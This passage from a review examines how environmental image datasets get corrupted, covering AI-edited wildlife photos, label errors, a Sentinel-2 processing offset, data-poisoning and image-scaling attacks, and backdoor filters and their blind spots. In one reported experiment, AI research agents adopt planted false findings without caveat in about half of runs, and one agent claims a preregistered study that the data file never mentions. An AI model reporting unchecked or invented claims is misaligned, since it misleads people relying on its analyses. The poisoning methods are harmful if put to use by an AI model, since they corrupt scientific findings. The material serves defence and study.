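*Camera trap classification with deep learning under ground truth uncertainty* (Hockerts, Stewart and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism and uses real disagreements between volunteers instead. In its main dataset, from Laikipia in Kenya, 12 volunteers classified each photograph. The team trained networks on labels that all 12 agreed on, then on labels with at least 90% or 66% agreement (at least 11 or 8 volunteers). They tested the networks on photographs that an expert had classified.

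Accepting more disagreement among volunteers improved overall accuracy, especially on photographs they found difficult. Accuracy rose for most species, including several that volunteers often misidentified. In this test, the team used 700 training images per species at every level of agreement, so the gain did not come from having more data. Accepting more disagreement did not improve performance on a different dataset.

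A lower threshold lets in more wrong labels but also more photographs of distant, blurred or half-hidden animals. Hockerts and colleagues suggest that training on such photographs helps a network, so this result does not show that wrong labels help. When they kept the natural imbalance between species, accuracy rose for common animals and fell for rare ones, and the networks' mistakes were more like those of the volunteers. They measured only classification, so the effect on occupancy is unknown. However, Bevan and colleagues found that occupancy results were least reliable for rare species, the kind that lost accuracy here.

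A deliberate attacker could concentrate false labels where they would change the result, rather than spread them evenly. Suppose a species occurs at 40 of 100 cameras inside a reserve and 40 of 100 outside it. If someone adds one false record at each of ten unoccupied cameras outside, the simple count there rises to 50, and the reserve appears to have 20% fewer occupied sites than the land around it. Ten false labels would be about 0.01% of a collection the size of the Kenyan one. An occupancy model would adjust the counts and change the exact size of the shift, but it would still treat all ten records as real.

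### Attacks aimed at the final estimate

No published experiment appears to have corrupted a public environmental image collection to push a chosen ecological or hydrological estimate in a chosen direction, but the idea is not new. *TrueBranch* (2020), a paper on checking forest conservation projects, points out that landowners who receive payments for ecosystem services have a reason to submit misleading drone images. They could send pictures of a neighbour's denser forest, change the date on pictures taken before logging, or add an adversarial perturbation that makes a model overvalue the forest.

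The nearest demonstration is *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (2025), in which Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck attacked GenCast, a Google model that predicts the weather from a global grid of recent measurements. They chose a place and a weather variable, such as wind speed around London, and calculated small changes to the measurements that would move the forecast towards a false value. The changes had to average zero and stay within the normal error of each variable.

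By altering about 0.1% of GenCast's input measurements, attackers could make it forecast extreme wind, rain or heat that was not coming. They could also hide real events, and in one test they shifted the forecast path of Hurricane Katrina away from New Orleans. This is evasion, since the model did not change, and the attackers needed full access to its weights. The inputs were gridded measurements, so the test is not direct evidence about labels or image archives. It does show that an attacker can calculate changes that alter a final environmental quantity, rather than changes that only increase the number of wrong answers. The same approach could in principle target the forest loss that a model maps inside one reserve.

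*Backdoor Attacks on Crowd Counting* (2022) describes a poisoning attack on models that count people in photographs. The attackers altered training maps that show where the people are. A model trained on these maps counted too few or too many people whenever a trigger appeared in a photograph, depending on how the attackers had altered the maps. Ecologists use similar models to count animals in aerial photographs, but there seems to be no published test of this attack on wildlife counts.

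Someone could also alter the table of results that a model produces, rather than the images. *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication* (2025) uses data from a trial of small loans to 16,560 businesses in Mexico. Deleting or duplicating at most 20 records, about 0.1% of the total, reversed the conclusion about whether the loans raised profits. *Data-Poisoning Audits for Causal Effect Estimation* (2026) proposes measuring this kind of weakness in advance by calculating how many plausible records someone would have to add to push an estimate past a threshold that matters for a decision. An ecologist could ask the same question about a table of camera-trap detections.

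In *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) tested whether corrupting shared data could change the conclusions drawn from it. They altered open datasets on five topics, including hiring discrimination and the safety of self-driving cars, and placed the altered copies where AI research agents could find them. To avoid spreading false data, they kept the copies in private repositories that looked public to the agents. In just under half of 450 runs, the agent's final report presented the planted finding without a caveat. Versions designed to reject a hypothesis worked about as often as versions designed to exaggerate it. None of the five topics was environmental, and the experiment did not involve changing images to mislead an image model.

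## What has been observed in public image collections

In a real collection, somebody has to notice an odd record or an unlikely value and then trace its cause, whereas a researcher running an experiment already knows which images or labels are false. The best-documented faults traced in real collections are retouched photographs, wrong labels and changes in processing, and most appear to be accidental.

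### The oriole that became a blackbird

An iNaturalist user uploaded a photograph that appeared to show a red-winged blackbird, a common North American species, in Brazil, which would have been the country's first record of the bird. Guokr (果壳) reports in *“国家级新纪录”，竟是AI修出来的鸟图* (2026), a Chinese popular-science article, that reviewers identified the bird as an epaulet oriole, which is common in Brazil. A Google AI tool had changed its appearance. According to Ryan, in *The Creatures Born From Code*, the user had touched up the picture innocently, and iNaturalist hid it after the alteration was discovered.

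Alexander Lees, an ecologist at Manchester Metropolitan University, and colleagues from Cornell University and iNaturalist described the problem in *Citizen science platforms must mitigate against the threat of generative AI* (2026), a commentary in *Nature Ecology & Evolution*. They also made a similar edit themselves, giving Google's Gemini 3 a photograph of an epaulet oriole from the Macaulay Library, the media archive for the bird-recording platform eBird, and asking it to "make this look better". The result, which eBird reprints, closely resembles a red-winged blackbird, which belongs to a different genus.

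Some news reports may have merged the two events. The Irish Examiner's *AI-altered images on birdwatching forums are putting research at risk*, a reprint from the *Guardian*, and The Next Web's *A rare bird appeared in Brazil. AI had put it there* attribute the request for a picture that "looks better" to the iNaturalist photographer, but this was the researchers' own prompt. Australian Photography's *Researchers warn AI could be undermining wildlife photography* makes clear that the researchers recreated the edit.

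The iNaturalist record is evidence that an altered picture reached a public database and that reviewers caught it. The recreation is evidence that a vague, harmless request can change the apparent species. Lees and colleagues expect their altered picture to fool both expert ornithologists and image classifiers, but this expectation is not based on a test.

### Why a retouched bird can change species

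A generative tool produces a new picture from the original photograph and the prompt, and fills in whatever the original doesn't show. A person retouching a photograph of a bird usually just removes whatever is in the way. Guokr asked two generative tools to sharpen a blurred photograph of a black kite seen from behind, with its head out of view. Both added a head that made the kite appear to face the camera, but its wings still had the pattern of its back.

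Another test used a prompt for a more prominent eye on a sooty-headed bulbul, an Asian songbird with dark brown irises. One tool made the irises yellow and another made them red. Naming the species in the prompt improved the eye, but the tool then spread the red patch under the tail down to the legs. These are single examples, so they show the kinds of error that occur but not how often.

The direction of the errors matters more for research. Red-winged blackbirds are abundant, bold and popular with photographers, while there are far fewer pictures of epaulet orioles. Guokr and Lees and colleagues both suggest that this imbalance in the training pictures may have biased the edit towards the blackbird. If so, retouching would tend to replace rarely photographed animals with popular ones. Many of the rarely photographed animals live in the tropics, where records are already scarce.

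Some edits change a bird without turning it into an obviously different species. In an example from eBird, an AI enhancement tool removed the food from a grasshopper sparrow's bill and generated a new lower bill. It also added a dark stripe beside the throat, a marking found on many sparrows but not on grasshopper sparrows. eBird warns that its curators could find such a picture very hard to detect.

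Photographers may not know that their images have been edited. In the iNaturalist forum discussion *AI edited vs AI generated images*, a user who identifies small American lizards called anoles described blurry photographs in which the animals had stripes that no local species has. All came from recent Samsung Galaxy phones. The user suspected that the phones' automatic processing had added the stripes, but had no such phone to test. If so, false stripes would appear in more photographs as more people bought those phones, and researchers studying striped and unstriped lizards could mistake the increase for a biological trend.

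### Animals that never existed

Some uploaded images do not show real animals. *Synthetic Species in Practice* (Anderson, 2026) documents the second AI-generated mantis image submitted to iNaturalist. The first had impossible anatomy, but Anderson thinks non-specialists might accept the second. Ryan reports that the uploader claimed to have found the insect in a Malaysian forest. It resembled a dead leaf mantis, but Anderson, who has made more than 26,000 identifications on the site, noticed that the head, antennae and markings were wrong. iNaturalist has since removed the image.

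Ryan also describes a picture of a willow tit at a bird feeder in north-east Scotland, which appeared on a Scottish birding site in November 2025. The species is extremely rare there. Lees recognised the picture as a fake from the bird's deformed feet and beak.

Lees thinks over-processed photographs of real animals are probably much more common than complete inventions. They may also be harder to deal with, because the date, place and observer can all be genuine, and checking that the observer was there will not reveal the over-processing.

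### What 1,400 flags can and cannot measure

The press reports say that about 1,400 of the more than 610 million images on iNaturalist have been flagged for AI use, or roughly one in 436,000. The Next Web adds that about 600 of the flags are for fully generated images. The 1,400 figure rests on the press reports because neither iNaturalist's published rules nor its flagging instructions include a total.

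That is the rate at which people have flagged images, which could be far below the rate of contamination. The two are related by:

altered images = flagged images × precision of the flags ÷ recall of the flags

Nobody has published the flags' precision or recall. If every flag were right and people caught one altered image in ten, there would be 14,000 altered images. If they caught one in a hundred, there would be 140,000, or 0.02% of the collection. Hawking (2026) reports in *Can AI Ruin Something as Innocent as Birdwatching?* that Lees and colleagues acknowledge that the extent is unclear and that many such images may go undetected.

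Recall probably also varies by type of record. In *Gemini 3.5 Flash & Species Accuracy*, another iNaturalist forum thread, a user suggests that identifiers may flag suspicious pictures only because an out-of-range record prompted a closer look. The Brazilian blackbird stood out this way. An edit that made one local antelope look like another would not, even though confusing two gazelles was enough to produce a false response to people in the Kenyan camera-trap experiment.

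Many of the 610 million images date from before generative editing was widely available, so the share of altered images must be higher among recent uploads than overall. Even that share would not be enough to judge the damage to a finding, which also depends on what the images are used to show. A few thousand altered pictures would hardly affect a continental count of house sparrows, but a single altered picture, if accepted, can add a species to a country's list.

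Sampling would give a better estimate. iNaturalist has used it for a different fault, observations that combine photographs of unrelated subjects. In its accuracy experiment, expert validators checked a sample of observations. Two of the errors they found at "research grade", the status a record gets when the community agrees on its identification, were of this kind. From those two cases, iNaturalist estimated that the whole dataset contained about 350,000 such observations.

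An estimate based on two cases is very rough. If the sample was random, with every record equally likely to be chosen independently of the others, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 40,000 to 1.3 million. The estimate is still a better guide than a count of complaints, because the validators checked records that nobody had reported. A similar sample of recent photographs could produce a first estimate for AI edits, although the validators would miss edits they couldn't recognise.

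### The platforms' rules on editing

iNaturalist's editing rules were in place by October 2025, before the commentary appeared. eBird and the Macaulay Library now share a policy that uses the oriole as an example. The rules for photographs are similar, but they differ on noise reduction and on what happens to a picture that breaks them.

| | eBird and the Macaulay Library | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|
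| Cropping and ordinary colour adjustments | Allowed | Allowed |
| AI noise reduction | Only at very low levels that add no detail | Allowed |
| AI upscaling | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Removing a branch or replacing the sky | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Response to an over-edited photograph | An "Over-edited" tag; the picture stays public | Users vote on its accuracy; a "no" result makes the record "casual" grade |
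| Response to a generated picture | An "Artificial" tag; only the contributor and staff can see it | A flag hides the picture and makes the record casual grade |

Noise reduction is a difficult case because it is often automatic. eBird warns that even the default settings of AI noise-reduction tools are likely to add false detail. A separate eBird guide accepts slight noise reduction, so contributors have to judge how much is too much. iNaturalist asks users not to vote against a phone's automatic enhancements unless the enhancements have clearly made the picture inaccurate. The pictures of striped anoles may or may not be inaccurate enough to vote against, and the person who found them usually identified the animals only to genus. This keeps the records usable for studies of anoles in general, but not for studies of a particular species.

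iNaturalist also has to separate edited pictures from invented ones. iNaturalist's *What should I do if I find an artificially generated image* reserves the flag for media that are wholly or mostly AI-generated, and sends altered photographs of real organisms to the vote. Users in the forum discussion found the distinction hard to apply. Google's tools can leave a hidden watermark in a picture, but its presence doesn't reveal whether the tool made the whole picture or changed part of it.

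Australian Photography reports that iNaturalist leaves records downgraded to casual grade out of the data it shares with the Global Biodiversity Information Facility (GBIF), an international database of species records. A scientist who downloaded a false record before it was downgraded would still have it. eBird's over-edited pictures stay public, so anyone who collects training images from the archive needs to keep the tags with the images.

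The same pictures also train identification tools. The Macaulay Library supplies training data for Merlin, an app that identifies birds from photographs and sounds. Altered pictures could make Merlin less accurate, and its mistakes could lead honest users to submit more wrong records. Hawking describes this loop as self-perpetuating. This risk is plausible, but nobody appears to have measured it in Merlin or in iNaturalist's identification model.

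### Wrong labels in standard benchmarks

An unaltered image can still have the wrong label. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for label errors in ten widely used test sets, six of which contain images. They trained models on each collection, flagged the items whose labels conflicted with confident predictions, and paid online workers to check them. On average, about half of the flagged items were mislabeled.

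The average error rate was at least 3.3%, with rates from 0.15% for a set of handwritten digits to about 10% for a set of quick drawings. The ImageNet validation set, which researchers have used for years to compare image models, had 2,916 errors among its 50,000 pictures, or nearly 6%. These are minimum figures because the workers checked only the items that the method had picked out.

The errors could also affect which model appears best. When Northcutt and colleagues corrected the labels, the small network ResNet-18 did better than the larger ResNet-50 on the ImageNet pictures that had been mislabelled. If such pictures had made up about six percentage points more of the test set, the smaller network would have scored higher overall. Larger networks seem to be better at learning the patterns in a collection's labels, including its mistakes, which raises their scores when they are tested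 against the original labels.

None of the ten test sets was built for environmental research, but ImageNet contains many wild animals. *Bugs in the Data* (Luccioni and Rolnick, 2022) examined all 13,450 validation pictures in ImageNet's 269 wildlife classes with the help of expert ecologists and found that 12% had the wrong label. That is about twice the rate that Northcutt and colleagues found for ImageNet as a whole, probably in part because the ecologists looked at every picture and could recognise species that online workers might not.

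The errors were concentrated in certain classes, and in some of these more than 90% of the pictures were wrong. Each class has 50 validation pictures, so a model that recognised one of those species perfectly would have fewer than five answers marked correct, while a model that had learned the mistake could score above 90%. Luccioni and Rolnick also found classes that overlapped or had no clear biological definition. Correcting individual labels cannot solve that problem, because two names may both be right for the same animal.

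The camera-trap experiments spread wrong labels evenly across species, so they did not test clustered errors like these. Such errors may have little effect on an ecologist who uses ImageNet only to pretrain a network and then retrains it on well-checked local photographs. The risk is greater for someone who uses the ImageNet classes directly to name animals, or who chooses a wildlife model by its ImageNet score.

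*Is conservation AI ready?*, a study of automated species identification in Colombia, points out that research grade on iNaturalist reflects agreement within the community and does not depend on a preserved specimen. Labels and accepted species names can also change later, so two teams that download the same photographs a year apart may train on different labels without either making a mistake.

### The Sentinel-2 offset

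Changes in processing can affect far more images than any retoucher could. ESA's 2022 offset applies to every new Sentinel-2 scene, and it does not affect all land cover equally. ESA's products store reflectance, the share of sunlight that a surface reflects, as whole numbers. For scenes with the offset, users recover it with:

reflectance = (stored number − 1,000) ÷ 10,000

Earlier scenes need only the division. If a user leaves out the subtraction, the greenness index NDVI becomes:

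uncorrected NDVI = (N − R) ÷ (N + R + 2,000)

N and R are the near-infrared and red values after the correct subtraction. The offset cancels out of the numerator but adds 2,000 to the denominator, so it reduces the index most for dark surfaces. The following values are invented but realistic for a dark conifer forest and a drying grassland.

| | Conifer forest | Grassland |
|---|---|---|
| Stored near-infrared value | 3,000 | 5,000 |
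| Stored red value | 1,200 | 2,000 |
| NDVI with the correction | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| NDVI without it | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| NDVI with the correction applied twice | 9.00 | 1.00 |

Without the correction, the two kinds of land have the same NDVI. A monitoring rule that flags forest loss whenever the index falls below 0.5 would flag the whole forest as lost in January 2022. A model trained on older scenes might instead start to confuse forest with grassland, shifting area from one class to the other without any obvious break in the images.

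Applying the correction twice is easier to notice than omitting it because it produces an NDVI of 9, and NDVI should lie between −1 and 1. Software that replaces negative reflectance with zero would instead return 1.00 for the forest, which is possible but suspiciously high. Omitting the correction is more dangerous because it produces 0.43, an ordinary value for vegetation.

Users have to read the offset from each file's metadata, because the date of a scene does not reliably show whether it needs the subtraction. ESA has reprocessed older scenes, and the new versions have the offset too. If a repackager keeps the pixels but drops the metadata, later users have no reliable way to find the offset.

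The number of published studies that missed the correction is unknown, so the offset is not evidence that existing trends are wrong.

### Lapsed web addresses

The faults described so far needed no attacker. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, asked how easily an outsider could tamper with real collections. For some very large datasets, the publisher distributes only a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures from those addresses.

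This gives an attacker an opening:

1. The publisher collects addresses and captions when the original pictures are online.
2. The owner of one of the websites stops paying for its domain name, and the name goes back on sale.
3. An attacker buys the name and puts different pictures at the old addresses.
4. Anyone who downloads the dataset afterwards receives the new pictures with the old captions.

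Carlini and colleagues use the term "split-view poisoning" for cases where a dataset's publisher and a later user see different things at the same web address. They checked ten datasets, including several versions of LAION, COYO-700M, Conceptual Captions and some collections of faces, and found that all ten were vulnerable. For $60, they could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either LAION-400M (about 40,000) or COYO-700M (about 70,000). Carlini and Terzis had earlier planted a backdoor in a model by poisoning the same share of three million captioned photographs.

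The study showed that real image collections could be poisoned cheaply, but the team did not poison them. They also searched the smaller Conceptual Captions set for domains that had changed hands and now served altered pictures, and found no evidence that anyone had already poisoned it.

Most standard environmental benchmarks are less exposed to this method. EuroSAT, for example, is available as a fixed archive of image files, so buying a lapsed domain would not change its pictures. Official Sentinel-2 scenes come from ESA's own services. Someone could still tamper with a republished copy. (Checksums can reveal a changed file in either kind of collection, if the publisher has supplied them.)

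Two kinds of environmental data are closer to the vulnerable design. GBIF's records often link to photographs on the servers of museums, societies and other contributors, so a training set built from those links depends on who controls the servers at the time of download. The second kind is collections filtered from general web data, such as RS5M (2023), a set of five million captioned remote-sensing images. About three million of them came from public collections that include LAION and COYO-700M. Later users can download RS5M as files, but the files would preserve any false picture that was online when its makers gathered the data.

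Carlini and colleagues also describe "frontrunning", an attack that does not require an expired domain. Some datasets are periodic snapshots of a site that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia. An attacker who knows when the next snapshot is due can make a false edit just before it. The snapshot then preserves the edit even if a moderator removes it from the site minutes later.

Citizen-science platforms also share copies of their records at intervals, so a similar attack could work on them. An uploader would not need precise timing if a false record could stay online for weeks before anyone questioned it. However, a new iNaturalist record reaches research grade only after other users agree on its identification, which makes a last-minute attack harder than one on an encyclopedia page. Carlini and colleagues did not test iNaturalist or eBird.

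### Whether anyone has attacked an environmental image collection

None of the real cases described above is a confirmed attempt to change an environmental model or finding by tampering with images. The Irish Examiner reports that Tony Iwane, iNaturalist's director of community support and a co-author of the commentary, told the *Guardian* that most of the AI-altered images were unlikely to be malicious. The invented mantis comes closer, because somebody submitted a generated picture with a false claim about where the insect had lived. The uploader's motive is unknown, and may have been only attention or amusement.

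The false wind reports that traced the border of Alabama were deliberate and entered an environmental database, but they were not images. Forged specimens are much older. Ryan recounts that Carl Linnaeus's circle accepted the Charlton brimstone as a butterfly species in 1763. The Danish entomologist Johann Christian Fabricius later found that it was a common brimstone with blue spots painted on its wings. It is still unclear whether the painter meant to deceive anyone.

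These cases do not rule out an attack that nobody has discovered or made public. eBird has a zero-tolerance rule for intentional falsification and may hide an offender's records, but its policy does not include a count of such cases. Intent is also hard to establish from image files alone. Ten false records of a species just outside a reserve could come from a saboteur, from one confused volunteer or from a phone that sharpens distant animals too much.

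## Whether people, AI agents and software notice

Most corrupted images are harder to spot than a North American blackbird in Brazil. A researcher can check downloaded images by eye, with an AI agent, or with software that searches for poisoned images. Experiments have tested all three methods, though mostly on data from outside environmental science.

### How a picture can change when software shrinks it

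Image networks usually accept pictures of one fixed size, so software shrinks larger photographs first. The fastest resizing methods discard most of the original pixels. When nearest-neighbour resizing, the simplest method, shrinks a photograph from 2,240 pixels square to 224 pixels square, it keeps one pixel from each block of 100.

In an image-scaling attack, an attacker who knows the final size and the resizing method can work out which pixels resizing will keep, and replace only those with pixels from a different picture. This changes 1% of the photograph. At full size, a person sees the original scene with a faint grid of dots, but after resizing the network receives the other picture. If the photograph is in a training set, its label matches what a person sees but not what the model learns from.

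The attack depends on the resizing method. If the software averaged all 100 pixels in each block, the attacker's pixel would make up only 1% of the result, and the original scene would still be visible. A user can also expose the attack by looking at the resized picture instead of the original. Camera-trap photographs are often thousands of pixels wide, which leaves plenty of room for a hidden picture. There is almost no room in EuroSAT's cut-outs, since they are only 64 pixels wide and rarely need shrinking.

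### A survey of people looking for a fault

In *Image Scaling Attack Simulation*, Kelly, Flanery and Chamon (2024) tested whether people would notice an image scaling attack. They sought students and staff in computer science and related fields, and 78 of the 129 responses met their requirements. The participants averaged 3.3 years' experience of computer science but less than half a year in industry.

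The participants had to work out why a colleague's network was bad at telling cats from dogs. They saw the network's layout and some of its training images. Each of these photographs hid a picture of the other animal, and the researchers had paired contrasting photographs, which made the dots easier to see.

On average, participants correctly ranked the training images as the most likely cause. However, only two of them said that someone had tampered with the images, and five more mentioned the noise. These seven made up 9% of the sample. Other participants suggested ordinary causes, such as a biased sample or dogs that looked too much like cats. When the researchers revealed the attack, 49% said they had considered that possibility. Some may have thought it too unlikely to mention, and hindsight may have influenced others.

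Kelly and colleagues then explained how the attack works, described the dots and asked participants to find the three altered images in a set of seven. On average, participants marked 57% of the altered images (about 1.7 per person) and 37% of the untouched ones (about 1.5), so almost half of the images they marked were untouched. People who had only just learned of the attack found more of the altered images than people who already knew about it, but they also wrongly marked more untouched ones.

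An ecologist might spot a wrong species that a computing student would miss. But the survey participants had reason to be suspicious, because the model was visibly failing. A model with a backdoor works normally on ordinary images, so its users don't get that warning.

### What environmental papers report about their data

A small master's study from Gothenburg suggests that many environmental papers give readers little to check. Mahagamarachchi and Chathurika (2025), in *An exploratory field study on the use of data management*, considered 28 papers that applied machine learning to environmental questions. They scored 26, leaving out a general overview and one paper they could not obtain in full.

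| What the paper did | Papers, out of 26 |
|---|---|
| Explained, at least in part, how the team selected data | 23 |
| Addressed whether the data were of the right age | 22 |
| Addressed whether the data were credible | 17 |
| Addressed whether the data were accurate | 15 |
| Made the raw data available | 11 |
| Gave code or detailed steps for repeating the preprocessing | 8 |
| Made the processed data available | 5 |

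In the standard that the students used, credibility includes authenticity, meaning the truthfulness of the data's origins. A point for credibility doesn't mean that a team searched for tampering, and a team may have run checks that it didn't report. The shortage of repeatable preprocessing is a more direct problem, because a reader who doesn't know how a team resized its images can't tell whether an image-scaling attack would have worked on them.

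Two students scored the papers using their own judgement, and they often had to infer what a paper meant. Almost all of the papers came from a single earlier review, and only three mainly used image processing. The figures are therefore a reason to look more closely at environmental image studies, but they are not an estimate of how those studies handle data.

### AI agents that analyse altered datasets

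An AI research agent can search for data, write the analysis code and draft the report, so a person may never open the files. When Gyevnár and colleagues planted false findings in open datasets as an experiment, they also recorded whether the agents noticed.

The five topics were immigration and fertility in Europe, hiring discrimination, police traffic stops of Black drivers in Philadelphia, the safety of self-driving cars, and the effect of generative AI on people's motivation. For each topic, one researcher made two altered versions of a genuine dataset, one contradicting its main finding and one exaggerating it. For example, the hiring data ended in 2021, so the researcher added invented studies from later years. Each version came with a misleading description file. The researcher put the files in private repositories on GitHub, Hugging Face, Kaggle or the Open Science Framework, which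 all host open data.

A second researcher separately wrote three prompts for each topic, none of which mentioned a dataset. Each of the three agents received every prompt five times for each of the two versions of the data, making 450 runs in total.

| Agent and model | Adopted the false finding without a caveat | Flagged a problem with the altered data |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.0% | 2.0% |
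| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.3% | 4.7% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 31.3% | 11.3% |
| All runs | 49.56% | 6.0% |

The agents flagged a problem in 27 of the 450 runs (6%). They attributed it to a mistake in method or reporting in 23 of those runs, and identified deliberate manipulation in only four.

The false conclusion appeared in 61% of reports after the shortest prompt and in 27% after the longest, which asked for a critical analysis. Much of the difference arose because agents given the longest prompt downloaded the altered dataset less often or decided that it didn't suit the question. Agents raised a flag in 3% of runs with the shortest prompt, 9% with the middle one and 6% with the longest, with no reliable trend.

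Agents that also had the genuine data did not always correct the error. Some doubted the genuine dataset because its methods were criticised in the false description file. One agent wrote that the altered dataset came from a preregistered study, although the file contained no such claim.

### A sceptical prompt and a provenance audit

Gyevnár and colleagues then tried two remedies in another 450 runs, 150 for each remedy and 150 for the shortest prompt alone. One remedy was a standing instruction to behave like an honest, rigorous and critical scientist. With it, agents flagged a problem in 30.67% of runs, compared with 8% for the prompt alone, but still adopted the false finding without a caveat in 16.67%. They used the altered data almost as often as before (81% of runs against 86%), but were less likely to include the result in their conclusions.

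The other remedy added a provenance audit to the same instruction. The agent had to make five checks:

- whether credible papers had used the dataset
- whether it had downloads, citations and other signs of use
- whether simple statistics, such as the range and the mean, showed anything odd
- whether it agreed with other datasets on the same subject
- whether someone might have manipulated it to distort a result

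With the audit, none of the 150 runs adopted the false finding without a caveat, though the true rate could still be as high as about 2%. Agents flagged a problem in 77.33% of runs. The altered data still affected 8.67% of the reports, which included a caveat or a partial warning. Agents often disagreed about the same dataset, so detection with the audit rose to 96% when the team counted a dataset as flagged if any of the three agents had flagged it.

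Comparison with other datasets had the strongest link to an agent's final rating of high risk. With the other scores equal, each step towards a worse score on that check multiplied the odds of a high-risk rating by about 648. The odds ratio was about 145 for statistical oddities, 33 for published papers and 30 for signs of use. Ratios this large from 150 runs are imprecise. They show which checks were associated with the agents' verdicts, but the team did not remove the checks one at a time to find out which ones the audit needed. The warning about manipulation was not the best predictor, though it may have made the agents more alert during the other checks.

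The audit advised against using a genuine dataset in only three cases (2%), each time because the data had real statistical oddities. But the team had not designed the altered datasets to pass the audit. An attacker who expected an audit could easily inflate a dataset's download count, but would find it harder to make false data agree with datasets that other people control.

Applying these results to environmental images is an inference, because all five topics were social or technological and all the datasets were tables. Gyevnár and colleagues suggest that agents may have firmer expectations in the natural sciences, which would help them notice a false result, but that seeing what is wrong may take more expertise. Some of the checks have counterparts for images. An agent could compare the forest area in two maps, or notice that NDVI falls everywhere in January 2022. But simple statistics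 that reveal invented rows in a table would probably not reveal a faint trigger in a few hundred satellite tiles.

### How a filter separates poisoned images

Software can examine how a trained network reacts to each image, which people and agents usually don't do. A network turns an image into lists of numbers, called activations, before it gives an answer. If a trigger causes the network to label a picture of a clearing "forest", the network reaches that answer differently than it does for real forest, and the activations may show the difference.

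In activation clustering, the defender trains a network on the suspect collection, records its activations for all the images with one label, and has an algorithm divide those images into two groups based on the activations. The smaller group is the suspected poison. A related method, spectral signatures, looks for images whose activations are outliers.

In *Detecting Backdoor Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Heatmap Clustering*, Schulth, Berghoff and Neu (2022) replaced the activations with heatmaps, which show how much each pixel contributed to the network's answer. On a poisoned image, the heatmap should be brightest at the trigger. The researchers put a yellow-green sticker, three pixels wide, on German 50 km/h signs, relabelled them as 80 km/h signs, and varied the share of poisoned images in the 80 km/h class.

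| Poisoned share of the class | Activations: poison found | Activations: clean images flagged | Heatmaps: poison found | Heatmaps: clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 90.8% | 3.3% | 99.9% | 0% |
| 15% | 99.3% | 27.5% | 100% | 0% |
| 10% | 96.2% | 13.8% | 92.9% | 0% |
| 5% | 20.7% | 40.1% | 90.8% | 0.1% |
| 2% | 0% | 46.0% | 0% | 46.1% |

The backdoor worked every time in all five cases, including the last, where both filters missed all the poison and flagged almost half of the clean images. The algorithm always makes two groups, so if there is too little poison to form one, it divides the clean images by some other difference, such as lighting. In a collection of forest tiles, it might separate summer from winter. Schulth and colleagues also assumed that the defender already knew which class to examine.

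What matters for such a filter is therefore the share of poison within the target class and not in the whole collection. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026), a study of medical images, gives the relationship:

poisoned share of the target class = p ÷ (q + p)

Here p is the poisoned share of the whole collection, and q is the share that the target class had before the attack. Suppose an attacker poisons 1% of a land-cover collection. If the target class is forest and forest makes up half of the images, the poison is 0.01/0.51, or about 2%, of the class, the level at which both filters failed on the traffic signs. If the target class has only 1% of the images, half of the class is poison after the attack, and the smaller group may be the genuine images. An attacker who wants to hide forest loss would choose forest as the target, which is the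 harder case for the filter.

### Collections with common and rare classes

Environmental collections nearly always have some classes that are much larger than others. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, found that this imbalance makes backdoors easier to plant and harder to find. In one test on handwritten digits with very unequal class sizes, 18 poisoned images were enough to create a backdoor that worked more than 95% of the time.

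One filter tests each image separately. A trigger usually affects the model so strongly that adding random noise to the image hardly changes the model's answer. The filter adds noise three times, records the largest change in any class probability each time and averages the three results. Suppose a model gives an image a 97% probability of being forest, and noise lowers this to 95%, 96% and 94%. If no other class changes by more, the score is 0.02. For an ordinary image, noise might lower the probability to 60%, 75% and 45%, giving a score of 0.37. The filter flags images with unusually low scores. Its cut-off is set using 100 images known to be clean, so that about 5% of them fall below it.

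Lin and colleagues compared their filter with 12 others on CIFAR-10 after making nine of its ten classes smaller than the remaining one. These are some of the results for a simple visible trigger:

| Filter | Largest class twice the others: poison found | Clean images flagged | Largest class 100 times the others: poison found | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 55.6% | 1.2% | 29.7% | 5.3% |
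| Activation clustering | 56.1% | 16.1% | 39.2% | 0.4% |
| CT (training with random labels) | 75.1% | 12.6% | 0% | 14.0% |
| Lin and colleagues' noise filter | 96.7% | 3.2% | 100% | 9.2% |

The noise filter worked less well against other triggers. At the 100-to-1 ratio, it detected only 52% of the poisoned images from one attack that gives every image a different trigger.

The test closest to environmental research used ten randomly chosen classes from a 2018 iNaturalist collection, with their naturally unequal sizes. Across six attacks, the noise filter found 75% to 87% of the poisoned photographs and wrongly flagged 11% to 24% of the clean ones. Lin and colleagues had proved an upper limit on false alarms, about 6% at these settings. The proof assumes that the trusted images come from the same distribution as the images under inspection, and the higher rates suggest that they did not. There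 seem to be no published tests of these filters on satellite or camera-trap collections.

### What a filter throws away

False alarms matter more when poisoned images are rare. If 500 photographs in a collection of 100,000 were poisoned, and the noise filter performed as it did against a simple trigger in the iNaturalist test, it would find 81.1% of the poisoned images and flag 18.7% of the clean ones.

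| | Poisoned | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| In the collection | 500 | 99,500 |
| Flagged | about 406 | about 18,607 |
| Left after removing flagged images | about 94 | about 80,893 |

About 98% of the photographs that the filter removes are clean. The 94 poisoned photographs that remain could still be enough to create a backdoor, since 18 were enough in the test with digits. If nobody had poisoned the collection, the filter would remove only clean photographs.

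The damage is worse if the false alarms fall mostly on one kind of image. A filter that looks for outliers tends to flag rare landscapes as well as poisoned images. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 tiles labelled "forest", 9,800 show ordinary forest, 150 show mangroves and 50 are poisoned. A filter removes the 200 tiles that differ most from the rest, including 45 of the poisoned ones. The other 155 could include every mangrove tile, even though the filter has found 90% of the poisoned tiles and flagged only 1.6% of the clean ones.

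A model trained on the remaining tiles might fail to recognise mangroves as forest and so underestimate the area of coastal forest. If the researcher took the test set from the same filtered collection, it would contain no mangroves either, and the model's accuracy would look normal. The same thing could happen if filtering removed the photographs of a rare antelope or the only night-time photographs of a species.

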